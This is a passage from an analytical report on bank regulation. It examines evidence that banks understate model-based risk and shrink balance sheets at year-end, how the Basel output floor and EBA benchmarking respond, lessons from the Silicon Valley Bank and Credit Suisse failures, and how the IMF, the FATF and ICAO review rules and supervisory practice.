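The Committee also examined the average risk weights of more than 100 banks. It attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to real differences in the banks' assets, and the remaining quarter or more to differences in the practices of banks and supervisors. Those practices include national rules of the kind that peer reviewers do examine, such as the EU's permission to keep government debt out of internal models. The quarter or more is therefore not an estimate of how much banks manipulate their models, and the Committee did not present it as one.

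Comparison with a median also cannot show which banks' estimates were right. Governments and large banks default so rarely that there were few actual losses to check the estimates against. A bank far below the median may have been the only one to judge the borrowers correctly, and if most banks were too optimistic, the median was too low.

In April 2016 the Committee published a study of loans to households and small businesses. It could not ask a group of banks to rate the same borrowers, because few such borrowers have loans from several international banks. But they default often enough that the Committee could compare banks' estimates with past defaults and losses. It again found that banks' practices differed, including in how they defined a default and how much they added to their loss estimates to allow for a recession. A bank that waits longer before it declares a borrower in default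 will record fewer defaults, and may estimate lower risks for the same customers.

### Do banks choose the estimates that save capital?

The thematic studies showed that banks disagreed, but honest disagreement and deliberate underestimation can produce the same spread of results. To tell them apart, researchers looked at whether banks' errors depended on how much capital the errors would save. Deliberate underestimation would produce that pattern, while innocent mistakes should not.

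#### German loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) draws on Germany's gradual introduction of internal models. From 2007, banks that chose to use these models moved their loans over one portfolio at a time. For some years, a bank's own estimates therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans, while the regulators' fixed weights determined it for the others. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only its estimates for the first could reduce its capital requirement.

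The researchers matched these estimates to the defaults recorded in Germany's central register of large loans. Where the estimates determined capital, they were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default rates and losses, despite their lower risk weights. Under the formula, a bank that estimates 1% when the true figure is 2% reports risk-weighted assets of 92 instead of 115 for a loan of 100.

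The financial crisis began soon after the change and caused more defaults than anyone expected, but it should have affected both sets of loans. It therefore does not easily explain why the errors were concentrated where low estimates were valuable. A stronger objection is that banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move to internal models first, and may have started with loans that later suffered more in the recession. To address this, the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year, some under internal models and some under fixed weights.

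The study also found that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based approach. A bank that believed its own low risk estimates would have had no reason to charge more, so loan officers probably knew that the borrowers were riskier than the regulatory model implied.

#### Several banks, one borrower

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company under a single agreement. Each bank reports its own estimate to American regulators and normally has no reason to expect anyone to publish it next to the other lenders' estimates.

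Banks with less capital estimated lower probabilities of default than other banks in the same loan syndicate. Across a whole portfolio, the estimates could differ by as much as 1 percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on those loans by up to a third. An increase of a third would take the constructed bank's ratio from 10% to 13.3%.

Some banks may be more optimistic than others and hold less capital because they think they need less. Plosser and Santos could partly rule this out, since the pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's estimates tended to fall relative to those of its partners when its own capital fell. The way the ratio is calculated also counts against this explanation, because low risk estimates raise a bank's reported ratio, other things being equal, so an optimistic bank would appear to be one of the better-capitalised members.

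The pattern was stronger for loans that were larger, riskier or harder for outsiders to judge, where underestimating risk saves more capital or is harder for a supervisor to notice. The weaker banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates the banks charged. This fits deliberate underestimation, but also a bank that spent too little on its models because it was short of money. In either case the bank reports too high a capital ratio, though a supervisor might respond to the two problems differently.

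#### Trading losses

Trading models offer a quicker check, because prices change every day. Under the rules in force at the time, a bank reported its "value at risk", an amount that its losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days. An accurate model should therefore produce about

250 × 1% = 2.5

such days, known as exceptions, in a year of 250 trading days. A bank with many more has probably understated its risk.

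In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted the exceptions reported by large banks in North America and Europe, meaning the days when a bank's trading losses exceeded its own risk estimate. When a bank's equity fell, it tended to have more exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was greater at banks with large trading businesses and during system-wide financial stress, when supervisors and investors most needed reliable risk figures.

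A sudden rise in market volatility would also produce exceptions, because the models rely on past prices. But it would affect most banks at about the same time, so it would not by itself explain why banks that had lost equity had more exceptions than others. It is harder to rule out that a bank lost equity because its traders held unusual positions, which then kept losing money. The researchers therefore also examined a point in the Basel rules at which a bank's benefit from underreporting jumps, and again found evidence that banks underreport to save capital.

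Basel penalized banks for exceptions, but some simple arithmetic shows why the penalty might not have been enough. A bank's capital requirement was 3 times its value at risk, and the multiplier rose in steps with the number of exceptions, reaching 4 at ten or more in a year. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is 10 and its daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution.

| Reported value at risk | Expected exceptions a year | Multiplier | Capital required |
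|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3 | 30 |
| 8 | About 8 | 3.75 | 30 |
| 5 | About 31 | 4 | 20 |

If the bank understates its risk by a fifth, the penalty cancels the benefit. If it reports half the true figure, it needs a third less capital even after the maximum penalty. Few banks would go that far, because the supervisor would certainly investigate 31 exceptions and could stop the bank from using its model. But even the bank that reports 8 benefits at first, because it needs only 3 × 8, or 24, in capital until the exceptions have accumulated. That helps if it is short of capital now.

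The three studies examined different countries and assets with different methods, and all found lower risk estimates where banks had more to gain from them. No single innocent explanation accounts for all three results. However, the studies are evidence about incentives and do not show that every bank with low risk weights is underreporting. They also cover an earlier generation of rules, and banks and supervisors have changed many models since.

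### Smaller on 31 December

Banks can also affect what regulators measure by briefly changing their business, a practice known as window dressing. A bank can do this without misstating anything.

The largest banks must hold extra capital because their failure could harm the whole financial system. To decide how much, the Basel Committee scores each bank on its size, its cross-border business, its links with other financial firms, the complexity of its activities and how hard it would be to replace. Banks designated as globally systemic are grouped by score, and each group has its own capital buffer.

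Moving down even one step on the list of global systemic banks can lower a bank's capital buffer by half a percentage point, which frees 2.5 of capital for a bank with risk-weighted assets of 500. The Reuters report *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) describes two one-step moves in the latest list of 29 banks. BNP Paribas moved up, which raised its buffer from 1.5% to 2% of risk-weighted assets, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from 1.5% to 1%. Nothing suggests that either move resulted from window dressing.

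Banks know in advance the date on which they will be measured. Most banks reported data as of 31 December 2024 for the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The exceptions were mainly banks with other reporting dates, such as 31 October for Canadian banks and 31 March for Japanese ones. A bank just above a threshold can let some derivatives expire in December, or lend less in short-term markets over the new year, and return to normal in January.

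The score is also relative. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. With 20 out of a total of 1,000, a bank scores

20 ÷ 1,000 = 200 basis points.

If one bank alone cuts its amount from 20 to 18, the total falls from 1,000 to 998 and the bank's score falls from 200 to 180. If every bank in the sample cuts by a tenth, the bank's share is 18 ÷ 900 and its score stays at 200. A bank's score rises if it does nothing while its rivals shrink, so window dressing by some banks gives the others a reason to do the same.

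A smaller balance sheet at the end of December is weak evidence of this motive, because many clients close positions before the holidays and some taxes and levies on banks depend on year-end figures. A better test compares banks that can gain from a lower score with those that cannot. Michael Naylor, Renzo Corrias and Peter Welz made this comparison in *The G-SIB framework incentivises window-dressing behaviour* (2024), using data from an impact study of banks. "G-SIB" stands for global systemically important bank. The Basel Committee cites their paper as evidence in *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation on changing the method.

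FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the adjustments were sizeable, especially in derivatives, and that window dressing accounted for around half of the year-end contraction the Committee's researchers observed. The other half presumably had ordinary causes. This estimate is more useful than a count of the banks that shrank, because it allows for those causes and still leaves a large effect.

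A peer review of national rules would not have found the problem, because the Basel standard itself specified year-end data. A country that copied the standard faithfully would have copied the weakness too. The Committee could correct it only by changing the standard.

In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values, according to Finadium. How well an average works depends on how often the bank measures. If a bank normally has 100 units of some type of business and cuts it to 60 for the last ten of the year's 250 trading days, its year-end value is 60, its average over the four quarter-ends is 90, and its daily average is 98.4.

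| Measurement | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Year-end only | 60 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 90 |
| Average of all trading days | 98.4 |

A bank could cancel out the large improvement from quarterly averaging by shrinking at the end of every quarter, which would bring its reported value back to 60. With daily data, it would have to stay small for much of the year to get the same result, and its importance to the financial system might then really have decreased. Daily data would be more expensive to report, however, because some of the indicators come from systems that banks do not run every day.

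The Committee took more than two years to act on its proposal. In May 2026, members were still taking stock of the work on window dressing (Basel Committee, 2026). On 16 October, the Committee published the final amendments and a consultation on the wider method for scoring these banks (Basel Committee, 2026). Members now have to put the amendments into their own rules, and a peer review could check whether they have done so. But someone would have to look at the banks' figures again to find out whether banks have stopped shrinking at the relevant dates.

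### Which data exposed each practice

| What researchers found | Data they used | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Banks assign very different risks to the same trades and borrowers | Answers from many banks about identical portfolios or common borrowers | Special requests by the Basel Committee |
| German banks underestimated defaults where this saved capital | Default estimates, later defaults and interest rates for individual loans | Germany's credit register and supervisory records |
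| US banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates | Estimates by several lenders to the same company | Confidential reports to regulators |
| Banks understated trading risk when their equity fell | Value at risk and the number of exceptions | Banks' own reports |
| Large banks shrank before the date that set their score | Figures for several dates in the year | Supervisory reports and a Committee impact study |

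Each comparison used a second piece of information about the same asset or bank. A bank's estimate that a borrower has a 0.5% chance of default is hard to judge alone. A reviewer can judge it better by comparing it with another lender's estimate of 1.5%, the interest rate on the loan, or the borrower's later default. A bank's published capital ratio combines thousands of such estimates into one number, and no reader can work back from it to the individual loans.

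Most of the data was confidential, and researchers often had access because they worked at or with a central bank. Bank supervisors have legal powers to demand such records. An RCAP team from abroad has no such powers, although its members could ask for bank-level data in a thematic assessment if the Committee chose to hold one.

Several checks also take time. Exceptions appear within days, but it may take years to show that a bank underestimated defaults on corporate loans. By then the bank may have paid out the capital it saved, and the managers who approved the model may have left. Peer reviewers usually have about a year for an assessment, which would be too short for this kind of test unless banks had kept their old estimates.

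### Limits on what models can save

In the final part of Basel III, the Committee restricted the use of models. Banks may no longer use them for operational risk or for changes in the credit valuation of derivatives, and they face limits on some inputs to their credit risk models, as A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) explains. One limit is a minimum probability of default, now 0.05% for most companies. This prevents a bank from treating a borrower as almost riskless, but it would not stop a bank from reporting 0.5% instead of 1%.

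The output floor applies to the total. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and again with the regulators' standardised weights, and must report at least 72.5% of the standardised figure. Let the constructed bank's loans count for 650 under the standardised weights. Then

floor = 650 × 72.5% = 471.

The floor had no effect when the bank's model produced 500. When the model produces 400, the bank has to report 471, so its ratio is 50 ÷ 471, or 10.6%, instead of 12.5%. The floor removes most of the benefit of the lower estimates without anyone having to decide whether they were honest.

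The floor's great advantage as a remedy is that the standardised weights are written into law, so other countries' experts can check them in an ordinary peer review. The accuracy of a bank's private estimates becomes partly a question about published rules. The floor also makes deviations in the standardised weights more important. If a country's discount for small businesses applies in the floor calculation and removes 24 of the 650, the floor falls to 626 × 72.5%, or 454, and the ratio rises to 11%.

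But even with the floor, the constructed bank could reduce its risk-weighted assets from 500 to 471 by underestimating defaults. Banks whose models produce results well above the floor could reduce theirs by more. The floor can also penalise an honest bank. A bank with much safer loans, whose correct model figure is 400 and standardised figure is 650, must also report 471. It then has some reason to replace safe loans with riskier ones, because its model figure can rise by 71 before its capital requirement changes.

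The floor's effects will take time to measure. The standard lets countries phase it in, and the transitional arrangements expire on 1 January 2028, according to *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026), the Basel Committee's announcement of its regular study of how Basel III affects banks. The study used data from 150 banks, and its estimates for 2028 assume that banks will not change their behaviour in response to the rules. This simplifies the calculation, but the estimates cannot show whether banks will abandon aggressive models, adjust them to end up just above the floor, or change the loans they make.

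Evidence from the United States will take even longer, because the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its version of the last Basel III rules on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Yearly comparisons of models

The EU has also made the Committee's occasional comparisons a regular exercise. EU law requires supervisors to compare the results of banks' internal models every year, and the EBA collects the data and calculates the benchmarks. For market risk, banks value a common set of financial instruments and report the risks their models calculate for them. For credit risk, banks report estimates for borrowers they have in common. They also report estimates for types of loan where the borrowers differ, if they can supply records of past defaults.

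Unlike a single study, the exercise lets a supervisor see whether a bank that was unusually optimistic last year has changed its model. It also identifies each bank to its supervisor, who must investigate if the bank's results differ greatly from those of its peers. If the bank's approach clearly underestimates the capital it needs, and the difference does not come from the risks it has taken, the supervisor must take corrective action.

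However, a bank knows that it is taking part in the comparison, and it does not make its money on the hypothetical portfolios. It may choose models that give normal results for the test instruments but low results for the unusual positions it actually holds. Comparisons of real borrowers are harder to anticipate, but they work only for companies and governments that borrow from many banks.

The EBA's benchmarks also have the same weakness as the Committee's medians. Suppose ten banks lend to borrowers with a true probability of default of 2%. If nine estimate 1% and one estimates 2%, the accurate bank is the outlier. Its managers may be tempted to lower their estimate, since the other nine need less capital and supervisors don't question them. EU legislators anticipated part of this problem and told supervisors not to push banks towards a single preferred method or encourage them to copy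 one another. Records of actual defaults offer some protection, but they show that the nine banks were wrong only after the borrowers have had time to default.

An unusual result is only the start of an inquiry. The supervisor has to ask the bank for its data, rebuild some of its estimates and decide whether safer borrowers explain the difference. If the bank's explanation is poor, the supervisor has to be willing to make the bank raise more capital.

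## Do reviews of supervision and results detect more?

Reviews of supervision can find weaknesses that a comparison of rules misses, because the reviewers ask whether inspectors notice problems and make firms correct them. But reviewers visit a country only once every several years, rarely examine individual firms, and have overlooked serious failures. The March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in the United States and Credit Suisse in Switzerland help show what each type of review could have detected. The Basel Committee had given both countries good grades for their rules, and investigators later read the supervisors' confidential records.

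### The liquidity rules that did not cover Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served mainly technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money they had raised from investors. Deposit insurance did not cover most of this money, and SVB put much of it into long-dated bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed it. The actual and expected withdrawals together were about 85% of its deposits.

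These figures come from the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Federal Reserve had supervised SVB, so it was investigating its own work. It assigned the review to staff who had not supervised the bank and who could read the full record. They had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight, and they acknowledge both limits in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023).

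When SVB failed, it did not have to meet the 30-day Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR) or the Net Stable Funding Ratio (NSFR). In 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced tougher standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories. SVB joined the lowest, Category IV, in 2021. Banks in that category had to meet the two ratios only if they had at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, and then only in a reduced form. SVB passed that funding threshold in December 2022 and would have had until late 2023 to comply.

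The reduced form multiplies a bank's expected cash outflow by 70%. For a bank with liquid assets of 75 and an expected outflow of 100,

full LCR = 75 ÷ 100 = 75%

reduced LCR = 75 ÷ (100 × 70%) = 107%.

A bank can fail the Basel standard and still pass the American version, as SVB would have. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have met the reduced requirement throughout the year before it collapsed. Its full LCR would have been about 91% in December 2022 and 83% at the end of February 2023, leaving it $14 billion short of the required liquid assets.

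Another $14 billion would have covered only a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw, so the full LCR would not have stopped the run on its own. It might have changed what SVB did earlier, since the bank would have had to publish the ratio every quarter and explain a shortfall. The Federal Reserve estimated that SVB was above the NSFR's 100% minimum, so that ratio would have given no warning.

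The capital rules also left out most of SVB's losses on bonds. SVB reported a CET1 ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022. Under the rules that applied before 2019, it would have had to deduct its losses on bonds it might sell, reducing the ratio to 10.4%, still well above the combined minimum and buffer of 7%. SVB also had unrecognised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. Those losses exceeded its CET1 capital of $13.7 billion, but the Basel standard does not require banks to deduct them either.

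The Federal Reserve partly blamed the 2018 law and its own decisions in 2019. The American Action Forum, a policy group, objected in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* that inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases were to blame instead. The rate increases clearly caused the losses, but every American bank faced higher rates, and few had combined so many long-dated bonds with so many uninsured deposits. The looser rules probably made SVB more vulnerable without being enough to explain its failure.

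### What the peer reviewers said about the American rules

The reviewers gave the American LCR rules, as they stood in December 2016, the top grade of "compliant". The full LCR applied to banks with more than $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures, the same thresholds as for Basel II, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III LCR regulations* (2017). SVB's foreign exposures passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020, so it would have had to meet the full LCR under the 2016 rules.

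By then the regulators had changed the thresholds, and the rules covered fewer banks. The Basel Committee's list of assessments contains no review of the American LCR rules after 2017, so that year's grade remained on its website. A reader who relied on the grade in 2022 would not have known that a bank with more than $200 billion in assets was exempt.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel NSFR regulations* (2023) graded the scope of the American rules "compliant". It describes the new categories' reduced requirements for smaller banks, but only as an "observation", which does not affect the grade. The assessment's cut-off date was 15 March 2023, five days after SVB closed. Thomas Hirschi, head of bank supervision at the Swiss regulator FINMA, led the team, and his staff were dealing with the crisis at Credit Suisse that same week.

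The United States had narrowed its definition of internationally active banks, the only ones the Basel standards are meant for, to its globally systemic banks and others with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. The team's sample of eight banks held about 99% of the assets of the banks that met the new definition. The main deviation concerned the funding that the banks needed for government securities and some very short loans. It changed their ratios, which averaged about 125%, by an average of 2 percentage points. The team graded that component "materially non-compliant" and the NSFR rules as a whole "largely compliant". The Basel Committee (2023) announced the result in July, along with the same overall grade for the large exposures rules.

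Peer reviewers in 2020 could have told the public that banks like SVB were no longer subject to the full liquidity rules. They would probably have treated the change as a permitted national choice. They could not have found that SVB itself was short of liquid assets, because SVB would not have been in their sample.

### What the American supervisors already knew

Supervisors had found many of SVB's faults. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The table is based on the Federal Reserve's account of how supervisors responded.

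| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic faults in how SVB managed its liquidity | Issued six findings but kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Ineffective risk management | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter, although it breached a regulation |
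| August 2022 | Widespread weaknesses in governance | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable estimates of interest rate risk | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Serious risks to SVB's safety, named in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board | Had still not delivered an enforcement agreement |

Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting that agreement, and the bank failed before they could deliver it. In three successive annual examinations, they had also noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but for most of that time they only gave advice. The bank had exceeded its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the latest breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which resembles the manipulation of internal models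 at other banks.

The Federal Reserve found no single reason for the delays. Supervisors had rated SVB as sound when it was smaller, and the new team that took over in 2021 was reluctant to reverse a recent rating. Regional staff usually sought agreement from Washington before changing a rating, although they had the formal power to act alone. Some staff felt pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before they acted. Supervisors told SVB in 2021 to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the agreement because they did not expect policymakers to support it.

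The hours supervisors scheduled for SVB also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. Across the Federal Reserve System, the number of supervision staff fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while banking sector assets grew by 37%. An outside reviewer could have obtained figures like these without judging any single bank, and they would have been a reasonable cause for concern.

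### Credit Suisse: good rules and a long list of interventions

Credit Suisse was subject to demanding rules. Peer reviewers graded Switzerland's capital rules "compliant" in 2013, and gave the same grade to its framework for globally systemic banks in 2016 (Basel Committee, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2016) and to its LCR rules in 2017 (Basel Committee, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2017). At the end of 2022 the bank reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% and an average LCR of 144%, both far above the Basel minimums, even though it had lost more than 100 billion Swiss francs of client assets in the last quarter of that year. According to Switzerland's Expert Group on Banking Stability, on 19 March 2023 it became the first globally systemic bank to face imminent resolution, the official procedure for a failing bank. The government instead arranged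 for UBS to take it over.

FINMA (2023) blamed Credit Suisse's crisis on scandals, management errors and poorly executed strategy, which had destroyed clients' and investors' confidence until withdrawals threatened the bank with immediate insolvency. None of these causes is a gap in a capital rule. The national supervisors' other tools did not fit the problem well either. The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023) reported that the Swiss National Bank's stress scenarios had assumed an economic shock, while this crisis began with events inside the bank. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning in a study that covered the months before the rescue.

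Unlike the American supervisors, FINMA had intervened often at Credit Suisse. Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse* lists 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 that led to 382 points requiring action. FINMA also opened 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank between 2012 and its rescue. The bank's managers often resisted, and responded to instructions by asking for regulatory relief (The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023)). Swissinfo reported that FINMA concluded it had reached the limits of its legal powers and asked for new ones, including the power to impose fines.

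FINMA was defending its own record, and a parliamentary committee that reported at the end of 2024 was more critical. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025) explains that the committee put the main blame on the bank's management but also thought the authorities should have been more alert to the danger. The committee particularly criticised a capital relief, known as the "regulatory filter", that FINMA had granted the bank in 2017.

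The filter concerned the parent company at the top of the group, whose main assets included its stakes in subsidiaries. Swiss accounting rules had let the parent value these stakes together, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. The rules then changed, and the parent had to value each stake separately. Suppose a parent has capital of 50 and two subsidiaries, each recorded at 50. One is now worth 70 and the other 30.

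Valued together: 70 + 30 = 100, so there is no loss and capital stays at 50.

Valued separately: a loss of 20 on the weaker subsidiary reduces capital to 30.

The gain on the stronger subsidiary does not count until the parent sells that subsidiary. FINMA let Credit Suisse calculate the parent's capital ratio largely as if the old method still applied. An argument for this relief was that the change in accounting did not alter what the subsidiaries were worth, but the parent could not use the gain to cover losses unless it sold the stronger one. The committee found the relief hard to understand given the bank's condition, and concluded that it had kept up the appearance that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements.

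A peer review would not normally have found the filter. It was a ruling for one bank rather than a provision in the regulations, and it came four years after the review of Swiss capital rules. It also affected the parent's own ratio, while Basel assessors mainly measure group-wide ratios. An outside reviewer could have found it by asking FINMA for a list of the exemptions it had granted to large banks.

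### How the IMF and World Bank review supervision

The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) goes further than the Basel Committee's reviews. As the Committee notes, the FSAP covers supervisory practice and wider risks to the financial system. The IMF and World Bank created it in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. The IMF conducts the assessments alone in advanced economies, and countries with the most important financial sectors must accept one about every five years.

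The assessors judge supervision by the Basel Committee's Core Principles, a separate standard on how to supervise banks. Under Principle 8, which *International standards for Risk-Based supervision* quotes, supervisors should keep a forward-looking assessment of each bank's risks, check whether it obeys the rules, and have a framework for intervening early. An assessor can't tell from a statute whether supervisors do this, so the IMF's teams interview supervisors and bankers, study how examinations work, and read supervisory files if the authorities let them. They also stress-test the banking system.

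In its 2019 assessment of Switzerland, the IMF found one weakness that bears directly on Credit Suisse. FINMA relied heavily on private audit firms for inspections, and the banks chose and paid these firms. The IMF recommended that FINMA hire the auditors itself and carry out more inspections with its own staff. Banks were still paying the auditors when Credit Suisse failed. But FINMA's own inspectors had visited Credit Suisse often, so a shortage of inspections does not explain its failure well. The IMF also judged the Swiss banking system broadly resilient to a severe downturn. That judgment was reasonable, but it did not address clients' concerns in March 2023.

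In its 2020 assessment of the United States, the IMF raised concerns about the lighter requirements for banks below the very largest, which had freed SVB from the full liquidity rules. The American authorities kept the new thresholds. The IMF had noticed a problem that the Basel Committee's reviewers later recorded only as an observation. But the IMF did its fieldwork before most of SVB's growth, and it does not publish findings about individual banks. It also could not have seen the slow response to SVB's faults, because supervisors issued the main findings in 2021 and 2022.

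The FSAP has also missed larger failures. In 2006 the IMF's assessors gave a favourable account of Ireland's banks, which needed a huge public rescue from 2008. In August 2008 they wrote that Iceland's banks reported healthy ratios and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient. Iceland's three main banks collapsed that October. In both cases the assessors were allowed to look beyond the rules, but they relied on the banks' reported ratios and on stress scenarios that were too mild.

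### Separate grades for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, deals with the gap between rules and practice more openly. Since 2013 its evaluators have given each country two sets of grades. They grade its laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, from "non-compliant" to "compliant". They also rate how effectively its system achieves each of 11 intended outcomes, as low, moderate, substantial or high. Most evaluators are officials from other countries, as in the Basel Committee's reviews.

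One outcome concerns supervision, and evaluators assess it with questions that Basel assessors don't ask. They ask how well supervisors keep criminals from owning or managing banks, whether supervisors understand which firms carry the most risk, and whether they impose sanctions that deter violations. They also ask supervisors to show that their actions have improved firms' compliance.

By November 2021, the FATF and its regional bodies had published evaluations of 119 jurisdictions. The results for financial-sector supervision, reported in *International standards for Risk-Based supervision*, show how far the two grades can differ.

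| | FATF members (30) | Members of regional bodies (89) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules "compliant" or "largely compliant" | 87% | 61% |
| Effectiveness high | 0% | 0% |
| Effectiveness substantial | 17% | 7% |
| Effectiveness moderate | 73% | 53% |
| Effectiveness low | 10% | 40% |

Among the FATF's members, which are mostly rich countries, about 26 of 30 had good rules on supervision but only five supervised effectively. A review that only compared written rules would have given the other 21 a good grade. In a wider 2022 review of its results, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions across all 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that the great majority had poor or moderate results in preventing money laundering.

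These figures may somewhat overstate the gap. In that round of evaluations, a country that amended its laws could ask for a better grade on them at a follow-up review, but its effectiveness grades normally stayed the same until the next full evaluation, perhaps ten years later. The published figures therefore compared fairly recent laws with older results. A "substantial" grade for effectiveness may also be harder to earn than a "largely compliant" grade for rules. The FATF has since shortened the cycle to six years and now gives countries about three years to act on the main weaknesses in their results.

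The United Arab Emirates had good laws but weak results when it was evaluated in 2020. It had brought most of its legislation into line with the FATF's recommendations, but the evaluators found that it needed major or fundamental improvements on most outcomes. They were concerned that so few cases of money laundering led to prosecution, especially in Dubai. The FATF put the country on its public list for increased monitoring, known as the grey list, in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the authorities had reported more prosecutions, fines and confiscations.

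Effectiveness grades also depend on what evaluators see. About €200 billion of suspicious or poorly explained money passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015. The FATF's European regional body evaluated Estonia in 2014, using an older method that did not grade effectiveness separately. The scale of the scandal became public only in 2017 and 2018, through journalists, a whistleblower and the bank's own investigation.

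### Does public listing change conduct?

A grey listing puts pressure on a country through banks and investors, who may charge it more or withdraw, rather than through an official fine. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries were faster than others to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. She also found that international banks reduced their business with listed countries, which supports her explanation that enforcement comes from markets.

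Researchers disagree about how strong the market pressure is. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, 2021) estimated that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. An earlier study, *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, 2017), found little consistent effect. The FATF lists countries with weak systems, and investors may be leaving them for reasons other than the listing, such as corruption or political instability.

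In *Re-thinking FATF* (2018), Mark Nance argued instead that the FATF's influence comes mostly from regular peer review and shared learning, and that accounts based on coercion overstate the effect of its lists. Switzerland and China made corrections during their Basel reviews, which fits his view. But learning alone doesn't easily explain Morse's results, because unlisted countries take part in the same reviews and change their laws more slowly.

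A more important limit here is that Morse counted laws, and a government can pass a law to leave the list without enforcing it. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested conduct instead in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies for clients in more than 180 countries. International standards require these firms to identify the real owner of each company. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens, which had been under strong international pressure, followed the standard more often than firms in the United States and several other rich countries.

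That result suggests that pressure can change what firms do, though it may also have arisen because the havens licensed such firms and the United States largely did not. Mentioning the international standard in the email did not make firms more careful. The researchers needed no legal powers or help from supervisors, and they obtained evidence about firms' conduct that years of official evaluations had not provided.

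Even if banks and company agents behave well, crime may not fall much. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, and it leaves out crimes that the controls deter. But it shows why the FATF cannot treat a prosecution or an inspection as proof that its standards work.

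### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how governments oversee aviation. In 1999 it replaced a voluntary scheme with compulsory audits. Its auditors check eight elements of a state's oversight, but do not certify airlines or aircraft. The first two elements are the state's aviation law and its detailed regulations. The next three are the regulator's organisation, its qualified staff, and their guidance and tools. The last three are whether the regulator licenses operators properly, inspects them, and makes them correct safety problems.

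The Basel Committee's jurisdictional assessments correspond roughly to the first two elements. The failures at SVB were mostly in the last element, because inspectors had found the problems but had not gotten them corrected.

ICAO publishes a score for each country, based on the share of audit questions that the country answers satisfactorily. An average of this kind can hide a weakness in enforcement. Suppose auditors ask 60 questions about laws, staff and guidance and 40 about licensing, inspections and corrections. A country that satisfies all of the first group but only 15 of the second scores

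(60 + 15) ÷ 100 = 75%,

although it passes only 15 of 40, or 38%, on what its inspectors actually do. ICAO therefore also publishes results for each element.

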